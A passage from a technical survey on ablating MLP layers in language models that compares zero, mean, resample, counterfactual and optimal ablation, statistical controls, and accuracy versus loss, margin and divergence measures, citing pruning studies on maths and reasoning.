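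*Refit the Probe* (2026) deletes a single direction from a model's internal vectors and compares the damage with that from deleting each of 500 random directions at the same layer. If n of the N random deletions do at least as much damage, the p-value is (n + 1)/(N + 1). With N = 500, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. A comparable control for a whole MLP would be to subtract from the residual stream a random vector with the same norm as the MLP's output. If zeroing the MLP raises accuracy by 4 points and random subtractions often raise it as much, the gain is no evidence that this MLP's output was misleading.

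Random ablations can have statistically significant effects. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026), which studies a model of gene activity, one set of random ablations changed the score by only 0.007, but the p-value was below 0.00000001. Comparing the results only with the intact model would have made these randomly chosen components look important.

The control also has to match the ablation in everything except the property of interest. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) withdrew its claim that ablating a concept at certain "handoff" layers suppressed it far more than ablating it elsewhere, after correcting the control. The original comparison ablated 2.6 layers on average in the main condition but only one in the control, and that layer was much earlier in the model. Matching the number and depth of the layers reduced the advantage from 41.9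 percentage points to a few points at most.

Another layer chosen at random is a weaker control for the MLP test. *Readable, Faithful, Used* points out that the random layer may itself matter for the task, which would make the tested layer's effect look too small.

### What accuracy misses

A layer can have a large and reliable effect on the model's output without changing accuracy. If zeroing an MLP cuts the margin on a yes-or-no question from 3 to 0.5, the probability of the correct answer (counting only the two options) falls from 95% to 62%, but the answer stays correct. If another question's margin moves from −0.1 to 0.1, accuracy rises although the output has barely changed.

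Changes in answers can also cancel out. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) removed a growing number of whole layers from the end of Llama 2 13B. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, but the share of answers that switched between right and wrong grew almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

Dutta and colleagues explain that wrong answers are less stable than right ones. Random damage may therefore correct at least as many answers as it spoils, even though a model usually has more right answers to lose.

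In Llama 2 70B, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so compressing the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. A disturbance that doesn't systematically favor right or wrong answers can therefore leave accuracy about the same.

A badly damaged model can still get a perfect score. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model has to continue with two digits greater than 32. Their method goes through the attention heads and MLPs from the last layer to the first, and permanently removes each one whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set amount.

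When García-Carrasco and colleagues removed components, including the MLPs, by zero ablation, accuracy jumped to 100% at about half the model's original size and approached 100% again when almost nothing was left. They suggest that the damaged model probably always answered 99, which is always correct because the starting years in the dataset end in 02 to 98. They did not investigate further, but an experimenter could easily check this by counting how often the model gives each answer. Comparing the damaged model's predictions with the intact model's would also expose the problem, because the intact model spreads its probability over many valid years.

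Scores near the top or bottom of the scale cause a different problem. If the intact model already gets everything right, as in the experiments of Geva and colleagues, no layer can test as harmful. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, two of the three interventions on Qwen3-8B were uninformative because the measured rate was already 100%.

When the intact model's accuracy is low, relative percentages exaggerate small changes. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, skipped whole layers and reported each score as a percentage of the intact model's. They warn that when the intact model scores about 0.10 or less, large percentage swings reflect sampling noise. On a 500-question test, for instance, a rise from 4% to 6% correct is a relative gain of 50% but only ten more correct answers.

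Some of their results at higher scores also look noisy. LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in masked words over several rounds, solved 38% of a 500-problem maths test. With one to seven layers skipped, its score was 100%, 108%, 92%, 87%, 105%, 97% and 84% of the original. The 108% is a gain of three points, or about 15 problems. Without counts of how many answers the skipping corrected and how many it spoiled, there is little reason to conclude that the two skipped layers were harmful.

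### The same layers under different scoring rules

The scoring method can matter more than any of this. In the MMLU comparison by Song and colleagues, described earlier, removing a whole middle or deep layer did much damage only when the model had to write its answer. It did little damage when they scored probabilities, whether they compared the answer options or treated the answer as a continuation of the text. The questions and models were the same, so the scoring method must account for the difference.

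*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds the same gap on individual questions. It examines questions that a model could answer before pruning, both by writing the answer and by choosing it from a list. After pruning, the model often could no longer write the answer but still chose it from the list. An MLP could therefore be useful when measured by written answers and useless when measured by multiple choice.

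Song and colleagues also compared tasks, again removing whole layers:

| Task | Model | Scoring | Effect of removing one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probability | Falls of up to 0.3 in accuracy for early layers; almost no change, or slight gains, for middle and late ones |
| MathQA (multiple-choice maths) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probability | Falls of up to 0.06, reaching into the middle layers |
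| Key–value retrieval (finding a stored value) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probability | Falls of up to 0.8 for the first few layers; almost none after that |
| Key–value retrieval | LLaMA-1 7B | Probability | Falls of up to 0.6 for the first two layers; visible falls at some middle layers |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | Qwen3 8B | Written answer | Falls of more than 0.5 in the worst cases, with large drops at layers 6, 23 and 35 |

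On a set of science questions, adding supporting evidence to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy and made the model less sensitive to the loss of a layer, especially a middle or later one. So the same layer may look more or less useful depending on what the prompt contains.

Accuracy drops of 0.3 to 0.8 are far too large to be noise on benchmarks of this size. The slight gains on HellaSwag could be noise, so labeling those layers harmful would require a paired test and a correction for the number of layers tested.

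The researchers conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But GSM8K differs from the retrieval task in its scoring as well as its subject. GSM8K requires a long written solution, in which one early mistake can ruin everything after it, so a layer may matter for GSM8K because of the answer's length rather than the reasoning. The small drops on MathQA, which also tests maths but requires no written solution, fit this explanation, though MathQA's lower starting score may have left less room to fall.

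*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also removes single whole layers and tests only written output. Some removals sharply reduced scores on maths and programming but left summaries largely stable, so writing at length does not fully explain the drops either. The layers that mattered most also differed between Qwen and Mistral models. A label therefore applies to a particular model, task and scoring rule, and an experimenter should test the format in which people will use the model.

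### Accuracy, loss, margin and divergence

Since accuracy responds only when answers change, experimenters often report a continuous measure beside it. The common ones have different blind spots:

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the model gets more or fewer questions right | Shifts that do not change an answer, or whether a gain comes from a trick such as a constant answer |
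| Loss on the correct answer | Whether that answer became more or less probable | Whether any answer changed |
| Margin | How far each question moved towards or away from the correct answer | Whether both answers lost probability to other tokens |
| Divergence from the intact model | How much the predictions changed | Whether the change helped or hurt |

Zeroing an MLP can raise both accuracy and loss. Suppose the intact model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 on three yes-or-no questions and 0.9 on a fourth, and zeroing an MLP changes these to 0.55 and 0.01. Accuracy rises from 25% to 75%, so the layer is harmful by the usual rule. But the average loss also rises, from 0.63 to 1.60 nats, which would make the layer useful. The average margin falls from 0.40 to −1.00, while the median margin rises from −0.2 to 0.2. It helps to look at the whole distribution because one confident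 mistake outweighs three small improvements in the averages.

Continuous scores are often more precise than right-or-wrong scores for the same number of questions. In an example from Miller, the probability of the correct answer on a true-or-false question is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Scoring each question by that probability gives a variance of 1/12, compared with 1/4 for scoring it right or wrong according to the more probable answer. The probability score therefore needs a third as many questions for the same standard error. However, it measures the average probability of the correct answer, which is not the same as accuracy.

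The margin is useful because its sign determines the answer, but its size depends partly on normalisation. If the last MLP's output adds length to the residual stream but nothing to the logits, zeroing that MLP can enlarge every margin without changing any answer, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

Divergence compares the two models' full predictions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(v) is the intact model's probability for token v and q(v) the ablated model's,

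KL = Σ_v p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v))

It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Total variation, another measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(v) and q(v).

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared total variation and KL divergence with the share of positions at which the most probable next token changed. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 open models, including some copies with layers removed. That share was typically about 1.05 times the total variation. Its relation to KL varied up to fourfold across models and texts, because a few tokens with very large changes can dominate the average KL. KL still ranked altered copies of one model on one text almost perfectly by the share of changed tokens, so it is reasonable for comparing how strongly the layers of one model affect its predictions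 on one task.

It does not show which way they affect the score. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split a change in score into the number of answers that change and the fraction f of those that improve:

A_ℓ − A_0 = (number changed / number of questions) · (2f − 1)

In the opening example, 60 of 500 answers change and f is 35/60, which gives the gain of 2 points. Among 17 compressed versions of a Qwen model that stayed close to the original, KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed answers and 0.00 with the overall score. Felicio found that two ways of pruning Gemma 3 4B produced the same divergence on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. A large divergence is a good reason to inspect a surprising gain, as in the greater-than task,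 but only a measure that uses the correct answers can show whether a layer helps or harms accuracy.

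## How does zeroing compare with mean, resampled and fitted replacements?

An experimenter can replace an MLP's output with zero or with another vector. All the common replacements remove at least some of what the MLP computed about the current input, but they differ in what they leave in the residual stream. In some experiments, that difference accounts for most of the measured effect.

Write m_ℓ(x) for the MLP's output on input x, M(x) for the intact model's predictions, and M(x; v) for the predictions when v replaces m_ℓ(x). The main choices of v are:

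| Ablation | Replacement v | What the experimenter learns |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How the model does when the MLP adds nothing |
| Mean | The average of m_ℓ(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′ | How it does when the MLP adds the same typical vector to every input |
| Resample | m_ℓ(x′) for a randomly chosen x′ | How it does when the MLP responds to an unrelated input |
| Counterfactual | m_ℓ(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited version of x | How much the predictions depend on the detail that the edit changed |
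| Optimal | The constant a* with the lowest average loss | How well the model can do when the MLP ignores its input |

Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation, define the constant as

a* = argmin_a E_x[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

Here E_x is the average over the task's inputs, and L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. No formula gives a* directly, so they start from the mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

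Papers use different names for these methods. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses "resample ablation" for what the table calls counterfactual ablation. Researchers also compute the mean differently. An MLP produces one vector per token position, so some use a single mean vector for all positions and others use a separate one for each.

### The constant part of the output

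The main objection to zero is that an MLP may add much the same vector to the stream on every input. Let m̄ be the average output, and split the output into

m_ℓ(x) = m̄ + d(x)

where d(x) is the part that varies with the input and averages to zero. During training, later layers always received m̄ along with everything else, and they may have come to depend on it. Zero ablation removes both m̄ and d(x). Mean ablation removes only d(x), and resample ablation swaps it for the varying part from another input.

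*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) credits this objection to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and illustrates it with a component that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing it could badly damage the model, even though the component's output carries no information about the input.

They therefore used mean ablation on their own small model, a three-layer transformer that continues number sequences. Replacing the outputs of the middle layer's attention heads with their averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that these outputs do not depend much on the heads' inputs. The result supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the model's predictions do not depend much on how the outputs vary, because the outputs could vary a lot without later layers using the variation.

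It is easy to work out how far each replacement moves the stream. Let V be the average squared length of d(x). For any constant v,

E_x‖m_ℓ(x) − v‖² = V + ‖m̄ − v‖²

The average squared change is therefore V + ‖m̄‖² for zeroing and V for the mean, the smallest value any constant replacement can give. For resampling it is 2V, because d(x) and d(x′) are independent and each contributes V. If the average output has length 3 and V is 4, the average squared change is 13 for zeroing, 8 for resampling and 4 for the mean. If the average output is zero, zero and mean ablation are the same. A larger change need not do more damage, because later layers may be insensitive to some directions in the stream.

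García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that zeroing an MLP is equivalent to deleting it from the model, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed bias vector added to the residual stream, which requires very little storage or compute.

### Very large activations as the extreme case

Some MLPs, such as the one in the second layer of Llama 2 7B, write the massive activations described earlier. Each of these activations is about the same size whatever the text.

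*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that setting a handful of these constant values to zero in Llama 2 models made performance collapse, while setting them to their averages hardly changed it. The experiment changed only those few values, not a whole MLP output, but zeroing the MLP that writes them also removes them.

An MLP can look indispensable under zero ablation, while mean ablation may show that the model needs little from it beyond a fixed vector. These results are compatible because the model needs the MLP's output but may not need that output to vary with the text.

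The method of averaging also matters when a model has massive activations. Suppose an MLP writes 1,000 into one coordinate at the first token of a 500-token prompt and 0 at every other token. The average over all positions is 2. Mean ablation with this average puts 2 where the model relies on 1,000, so it does nearly the same damage as zeroing. Averaging each position separately across prompts keeps the 1,000, but this may fail if the large value sits at a token such as the first full stop, whose position varies between prompts.

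### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can make a model's predictions worse. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing introduces false information, which may lead the model to treat the input as a different one. The false information may also conflict with the rest of the residual stream and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

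A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose an MLP writes 11 into one coordinate when the answer to a question is yes, and 9 when it is no. A later layer subtracts 10 and doubles the result to get the margin of "yes" over "no". The answer is yes for half of the questions.

| Replacement | Value written | Margin | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 or 9 | +2 or −2, always correct | 100% | 0.13 |
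| Mean | 10 | 0 | A tie on every question | 0.69 |
| Resample | 11 or 9 at random | +2 or −2 at random | About 50% | 1.13 |
| Zero | 0 | −20 | 50% | 10.0 |

All three replacements delete the same information, because none of them depends on the question. The mean, which is also the optimal constant here, leaves the model undecided. Resampling makes the model fairly confident and wrong half the time, which adds 0.43 to the loss. Zeroing adds 9.3, because the later layer still subtracts 10 and the model becomes certain that every answer is no. Losing the MLP's information about the question does not explain that certainty.

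Spoofing usually lowers accuracy, so it tends to make more layers look useful under zero ablation. But it can also raise accuracy. Suppose zeroing an MLP makes the model answer "no" to every question, and "no" is correct 60% of the time. The zeroed model would score 60%. If the MLP's signal was right only 55% of the time, the MLP would test as harmful, even though the zeroed model scored higher only by always answering "no".

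### Why the optimal constant has the smallest gap

Li and Janson measure importance by the ablation loss gap, the average loss of the ablated model minus that of the intact one. They prove that the optimal constant gives the smallest gap among replacements independent of the input.

Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the MLP's output:

g(a) = E_x[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

Suppose the experimenter chooses the replacement A independently of the input x. A is always 0 in zero ablation, always m̄ in mean ablation, and random in resample ablation. The inputs that receive a particular value a are then a representative sample of all inputs, so their average loss is g(a). The average loss over all inputs and replacements is therefore E_A[g(A)].

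By definition, g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a. An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) is also at least g(a*), so

g(a*) ≤ E_A[g(A)]

The intact model's own loss is the same in both gaps, so the optimal gap is no larger than the other.

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the edited prompt π(x) depends on x. For example, if the edit changes only the names in a sentence, the replacement still contains correct information about the rest of the sentence.

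Every replacement covered by the proof deletes all of the MLP's information about the input, so Li and Janson conclude that any excess in a method's gap over the optimal one must come from spoofing. They accept that the optimal constant may still spoof somewhat, since every possible value may convey something to later layers. The gap could also be smaller than the loss from deletion alone, because a constant fitted to a task can supply facts that hold across the whole task, such as which answers are common.

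The optimal constant would equal the mean (a = m̄) if L were the squared error and later layers responded linearly to the MLP's output, in the same way on every input. Real transformers are not linear, so the two constants can be far apart.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the store. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with other random names. They measured the gap for every attention head and every MLP:

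| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

(Counterfactual mean ablation uses the average output over the edited prompts.)

For the median component, zeroing produced a gap about nine times the optimal gap. By Li and Janson's argument, about eight-ninths of the apparent damage from zeroing therefore came from spoofing. Mean replacement produced a gap three times the optimal one. Going by these medians, resampling produced nearly twice the gap that mean replacement did, which fits the factor of two in squared distance derived above.

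The rank correlations measure how closely two methods agree on the order of the components' importance. Zero ablation agreed least with counterfactual ablation, and optimal ablation agreed most. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because it changes few details of the prompt and so creates few conflicts in the residual stream. But it is not a ground truth, and although its correlation of 0.907 with optimal ablation shows that the two methods largely agree, both are designed to limit spoofing and could still share some errors.

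These figures are also weak evidence about MLPs in particular. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and only 12 MLPs, so the median component is almost certainly typical of heads. An MLP writes to the stream for its whole layer and may well have a larger constant part than a single head, in which case zeroing it would involve even more spoofing. The figures combine heads and MLPs, so they cannot confirm this.

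### Why this gap cannot show that a layer is harmful

The ablation loss gap measures how far predictions move from the intact model's, whether or not the intact model was right. We therefore cannot use it, or KL divergence, to determine whether a change helped or hurt accuracy, and none of the figures above measure how often zeroing is wrong about whether a layer does harm.

Li and Janson note that many researchers compare the predictions with the correct answers instead. The proof still works with that loss, because it makes no use of what the predictions are compared with. This gives two results for the useful-or-harmful test, if the experimenter measures loss and finds the true optimum:

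- If zeroing an MLP lowers the loss, the optimal constant lowers it at least as much.
- If even the optimal constant raises the loss, no replacement that is independent of the input can lower it.

A layer that is useful under optimal ablation must therefore also be useful under zero ablation. The reverse does not hold, because the loss after zeroing may come entirely from spoofing.

Optimal ablation may wrongly label an MLP harmful, because the fitted constant may help for reasons unrelated to the MLP it replaces. For example, Phi-3.5-mini answers "no" too often on *PragWorld*'s manual split, so a constant that pushed the model towards "yes" might lower the loss whatever the MLP had been doing. To check for this, an experimenter could fit a second constant and add it to the MLP's normal output. If adding it helps as much as replacing the output does, the gain from replacement is not evidence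 that the MLP was harmful.

### When zero and mean agree

Several recent studies ran both zero and mean ablation. The two methods' results agreed most closely in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, where Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Each unit they ablated is a single coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, which is much smaller than an MLP. For each of 67 points of English grammar, they ablated the 1% of units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences, then measured how often the model still gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

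The accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues explain that the mean activations in the first five models are close to zero, around 0.0001 or less, whereas those in GPT-2 XL often differ significantly from zero.

So in those five models the two methods made almost the same change, which explains the near-perfect correlation. The correlation does not show that zero is a safe replacement where the mean is large, or that the average MLP output in these models is close to the zero vector. An average can be tiny in nearly every coordinate and huge in two or three, as massive activations demonstrate.

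More surprisingly, zeroing a random 1% of units as a control in this study lowered accuracy by 1.68 points, while setting random units to the mean lowered it by 5.82. For the selected units, zeroing lowered accuracy by 7.61 points and using the mean lowered it by 7.88. Switching from zero to the mean therefore cut the difference between selected and random units from 5.9 points to 2.1.

This suggests that replacing with the mean doesn't always do less damage than zeroing. The reason may be how the researchers computed the mean. They describe it as taken over all units in all layers, which could mean one pooled number instead of each unit's own average. In a model whose unit averages differ widely, a pooled number would be far from most of them, and the extra damage presumably comes mostly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma.

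### Checks that removed whole MLPs or attention heads

Li and Subramani tested something closer to an MLP ablation. They studied circuits, which are sets of components that together account for a model's behaviour on a task. They used two automatic selection methods to find circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs for six tasks in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on its own task and on the others. They used zero ablation for the main experiments but call zero an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component.

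Repeating the experiments with mean ablation, which averaged each position separately over altered prompts, gave accuracy drops that correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation for both selection methods. The main conclusions also held. One measure was the extra accuracy lost by removing a circuit instead of a random set with the same size and mix of components, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. For the first selection method, it averaged 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation.

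This is good evidence that the choice of replacement matters little for large circuits, but weak evidence about single MLPs. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for one prompt contained an average of 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLPs, depending on the task. A model that has lost nearly all its MLPs will fail no matter which vectors replace them, and failures of that size can produce a high correlation by themselves. Testing whether a layer helps or harms accuracy usually depends on changes of a few points, and two methods could correlate well overall but disagree about the sign of such small changes.

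Li and Subramani repeated the comparison with circuits made of individual MLP neurons, and the correlations were lower, at 0.86 and 0.80.

Results for small sets of attention heads are similar. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the five heads that matter most for maths in Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. On simple arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. Zeroing did slightly more damage, but the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of about 4 to 9 points. On general language tests, both methods lowered scores by 1.0 point. Bair and colleagues chose these heads because zeroing them has a large effect, so the comparison would miss heads that matter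 only under mean ablation.

### Checks that favoured one method

The choice of replacement made a large difference when García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small. They tested the model on the greater-than task, where zeroing produced a misleading 100%, and on predicting the third letter of an acronym, such as the O in CEO.

Zero ablation could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy fell quickly towards zero. Mean ablation shrank it by 33% with 100% accuracy, keeping all the MLPs but only 2 of the 144 attention heads. Removing MLPs as well made the model 66% smaller, with 3 heads and 6 MLPs, and gave 83.6% accuracy.

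Zero ablation was also noisier. Repeated runs with the same threshold for removing a component produced models of different sizes and accuracies. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zeroing a component is more likely to give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. Because their method removes many components in turn, the missing constants accumulate. A test that zeroes one MLP and then restores it should be less affected.

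In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report results that favoured zeroing. Reward models score possible responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train language models. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, some to prefer helpful responses, some to prefer harmless ones and some to do both. They then ablated the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. Zeroing these neurons in the harmlessness models, for example, lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points.

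Tanwar and Atanasova also tried mean ablation, but its effects varied much more from model to model than those of zeroing. They say they used zeroing throughout for that reason and to minimise unintended changes to the distribution of activations.

The stability is a practical advantage, but it does not show that zeroing measures the right thing. In the yes-or-no example above, zeroing gives the same result every time, and nearly all of the added loss comes from spoofing. The differences between models under mean ablation could also be real.

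The argument about unintended changes is harder to accept. A neuron's mean is always at least as close to its normal values as zero is, measured by average squared distance. These neurons had the highest average activations, so zero was especially far from their normal values. Zeroing removed a large constant that mean ablation would have kept, which may be why its effects were more uniform.

### What zero avoids

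Despite these problems, zeroing has the advantage of needing no reference data. Two laboratories that zero the same MLP make exactly the same change, whereas with mean replacement their changes match only if they average over the same inputs in the same way. Zeroing is also the right choice for testing the effect of deleting the MLP to make the model smaller, since deletion would also remove the constant part of its output.

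Mean ablation preserves whatever the MLP's outputs have in common across the reference set, so the choice of set matters. Suppose an MLP adds a vector that makes the model answer "yes" or "no" instead of beginning an explanation. If it adds this vector on every prompt in a yes-or-no benchmark, the benchmark average contains the vector, so mean ablation leaves it in place and the MLP looks unimportant. An average over ordinary web text would mostly lack the vector, so the same MLP could look essential. Optimal ablation has the same problem, because Li and Janson fit the constant on the task's own inputs.

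This may have affected the pruned models of García-Carrasco and colleagues. Averaged over repeated runs, the models kept only 20% to 57% of the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand as important for the three tasks. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that an average over the task's prompts can stand in for some of those heads, or that some never contributed much.

The mean can also be a vector that the MLP never writes. In the yes-or-no example, the MLP writes 11 or 9, never the average, 10. This was harmless there because 10 happened to mean "undecided", but a later nonlinear layer could respond unpredictably to an in-between value. Averaging also shortens vectors, since the varying parts cancel out. This often shortens the stream too, and normalisation then magnifies what remains, as it does after zeroing, though usually by less.

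Resampling avoids unnatural vectors, because every replacement is an output that the MLP produced on another input. But it adds noise, because whether the model still answers a question correctly may depend on which input supplied the replacement. An experimenter should therefore repeat the test with several inputs. With ten draws per question, a 32-layer model and 500 questions need 160,500 runs, compared with 16,500 for zeroing. Prompts of different lengths are also hard to align, so the vector from the seventh token of one prompt may replace the vector for a different kind of word in another.

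Counterfactual ablation avoids that mismatch if the two prompts line up token by token, but someone has to write the pairs. Li and Janson point out that each new task needs its own way of editing prompts, and that suitable pairs may be impossible to find for some tasks. *PragWorld* already has pairs, because each conversation comes with altered versions. But when the alteration reverses the correct answer, the replacement would carry evidence for the wrong answer instead of no evidence. The ablation would then test whether the MLP's output can change the answer, not how the model does without that output.

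Running mean ablation alongside zero ablation avoids some of these limits with modest extra compute. One pass over a set of reference prompts gives the means for every layer, and testing them takes another 16,000 runs in the example above. If zeroing an MLP lowers accuracy but replacing its output with the mean over similar prompts does not, the model probably needs the constant part of that output more than the part that varies with the question. A layer can even appear helpful under one method and harmful under the other.

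*PragWorld* reports only zero ablation. One of the three layers it labels useful in Phi-3.5-mini is layer 2, near the start of the model. The MLP that writes massive activations in Llama 2 7B is also near the start. If layer 2 of Phi-3.5-mini also writes them, *PragWorld* could have labeled it useful even if it contributes nothing specific to the conversations. Mean ablation with a separate average for each position would be a simple way to test this.

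## Which layers have been found to help or to harm?

Early experiments found that removing a single layer from a language model usually does little harm, unless it is the first. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) replaced each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn with one that passes the residual stream on unchanged. Removing the first layer ruined the model, but removing any other barely raised its perplexity on general text.

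In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) also removed whole layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they deleted a middle layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, the models kept 72–95% of their original next-token predictions. Without the first layer, the models spread their probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the step that looks up a vector for each token. Later layers never receive the raw embeddings during training, so they cannot process them.

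The middle layers may be robust partly because the residual stream lets a model combine many short paths through the network instead of depending on one long path. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, possibly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, or because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

Results on multiple-choice tests were similar. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed roughly flat until 45–55% of the layers were removed in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen models, and then dropped suddenly to chance. In *No Free Swap* (2026), removing the first layer of GPT-2 Medium lowered mean accuracy over several tasks by 18.0%, and removing layer 5 lowered it by 1.6%.

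### Layers that maths depends on

Small changes in a model's output do more damage in a written solution than in these tests. If removing a layer changes one token in twenty, a 150-token solution will contain seven or eight changed tokens, and a single wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

Nepal and colleagues removed whole layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested the models on 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and the 500 competition problems of MATH500. Apart from the very early layers, removing layer 23 did the most damage in Qwen, and removing layer 15 or 18 did the most in Llama. Accuracy fell by 60–80%, far more than noise could explain with this many problems.

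The same layers were critical at every level of difficulty and in four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Nepal and colleagues conclude that a model's original training determines which layers matter for maths and that later training preserves this pattern. In *PragWorld*, however, fine-tuning turned harmful layers into useful ones. The two results are compatible, because a layer's small effect can switch from harmful to helpful without changing which layers cause the largest drops in accuracy when zeroed out.

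On 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, the largest drops in accuracy were only 10–30%, and no layer stood out. But the scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. The trivia questions also required no calculation, and the maths answers seem to have gone wrong in the calculations. For example, without layer 23, Qwen wrote a fluent solution that gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300, and without layer 15, Llama gave 20/8 as 4.

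*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, by largely the same researchers, tested this explanation by giving Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scoring only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of the model still lowered accuracy substantially, so the damage doesn't depend on errors building up over a long solution, although such errors may make it worse.

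In the study's wider tests, the layers whose removal most damaged maths and programming scores differed between models. Removing other layers had little effect, including some early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama.

In Qwen, removing layer 23, the layer that mattered most for maths, also caused many more mismatched brackets in code. This suggests that the layer helps the model handle exact symbols in general, not just reason mathematically. Some failures, such as those after removing Qwen's layer 2, were due to repetitive text, but the text stayed fluent near the sharpest drops in accuracy in Qwen and Llama.

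Nepal and colleagues offer a tentative account of what the critical layers do. At each layer they sorted the vectors of all tokens in a long prompt into clusters, and compared the clusters C_ℓ with the clusters C_0 after the first layer. Their measure was normalised mutual information:

NMI = I(C_0, C_ℓ) / ((H(C_0) + H(C_ℓ)) / 2)

Here I measures how much one grouping tells us about the other, and H is the entropy of a grouping. Identical groupings score 1. The score fell sharply on maths problems between layers 13 and 18 in Llama and between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen, the regions that contain the critical layers, but it hardly fell on trivia. The researchers suggest that these layers mix different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, and that solving a problem requires this mixing. They call the analysis exploratory, and it used only one long prompt per task. A regrouping at the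 same depth as a critical layer may also be a side effect of whatever makes the layer critical.

Long reasoning can be even more sensitive to removing layers. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B, starting with those that changed the residual stream least. MMLU accuracy fell gradually, but performance collapsed after they removed just one layer on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the model with one layer missing did about as well as the original or slightly better, but a slight gain on so few questions isn't good evidence that the layer was harmful.

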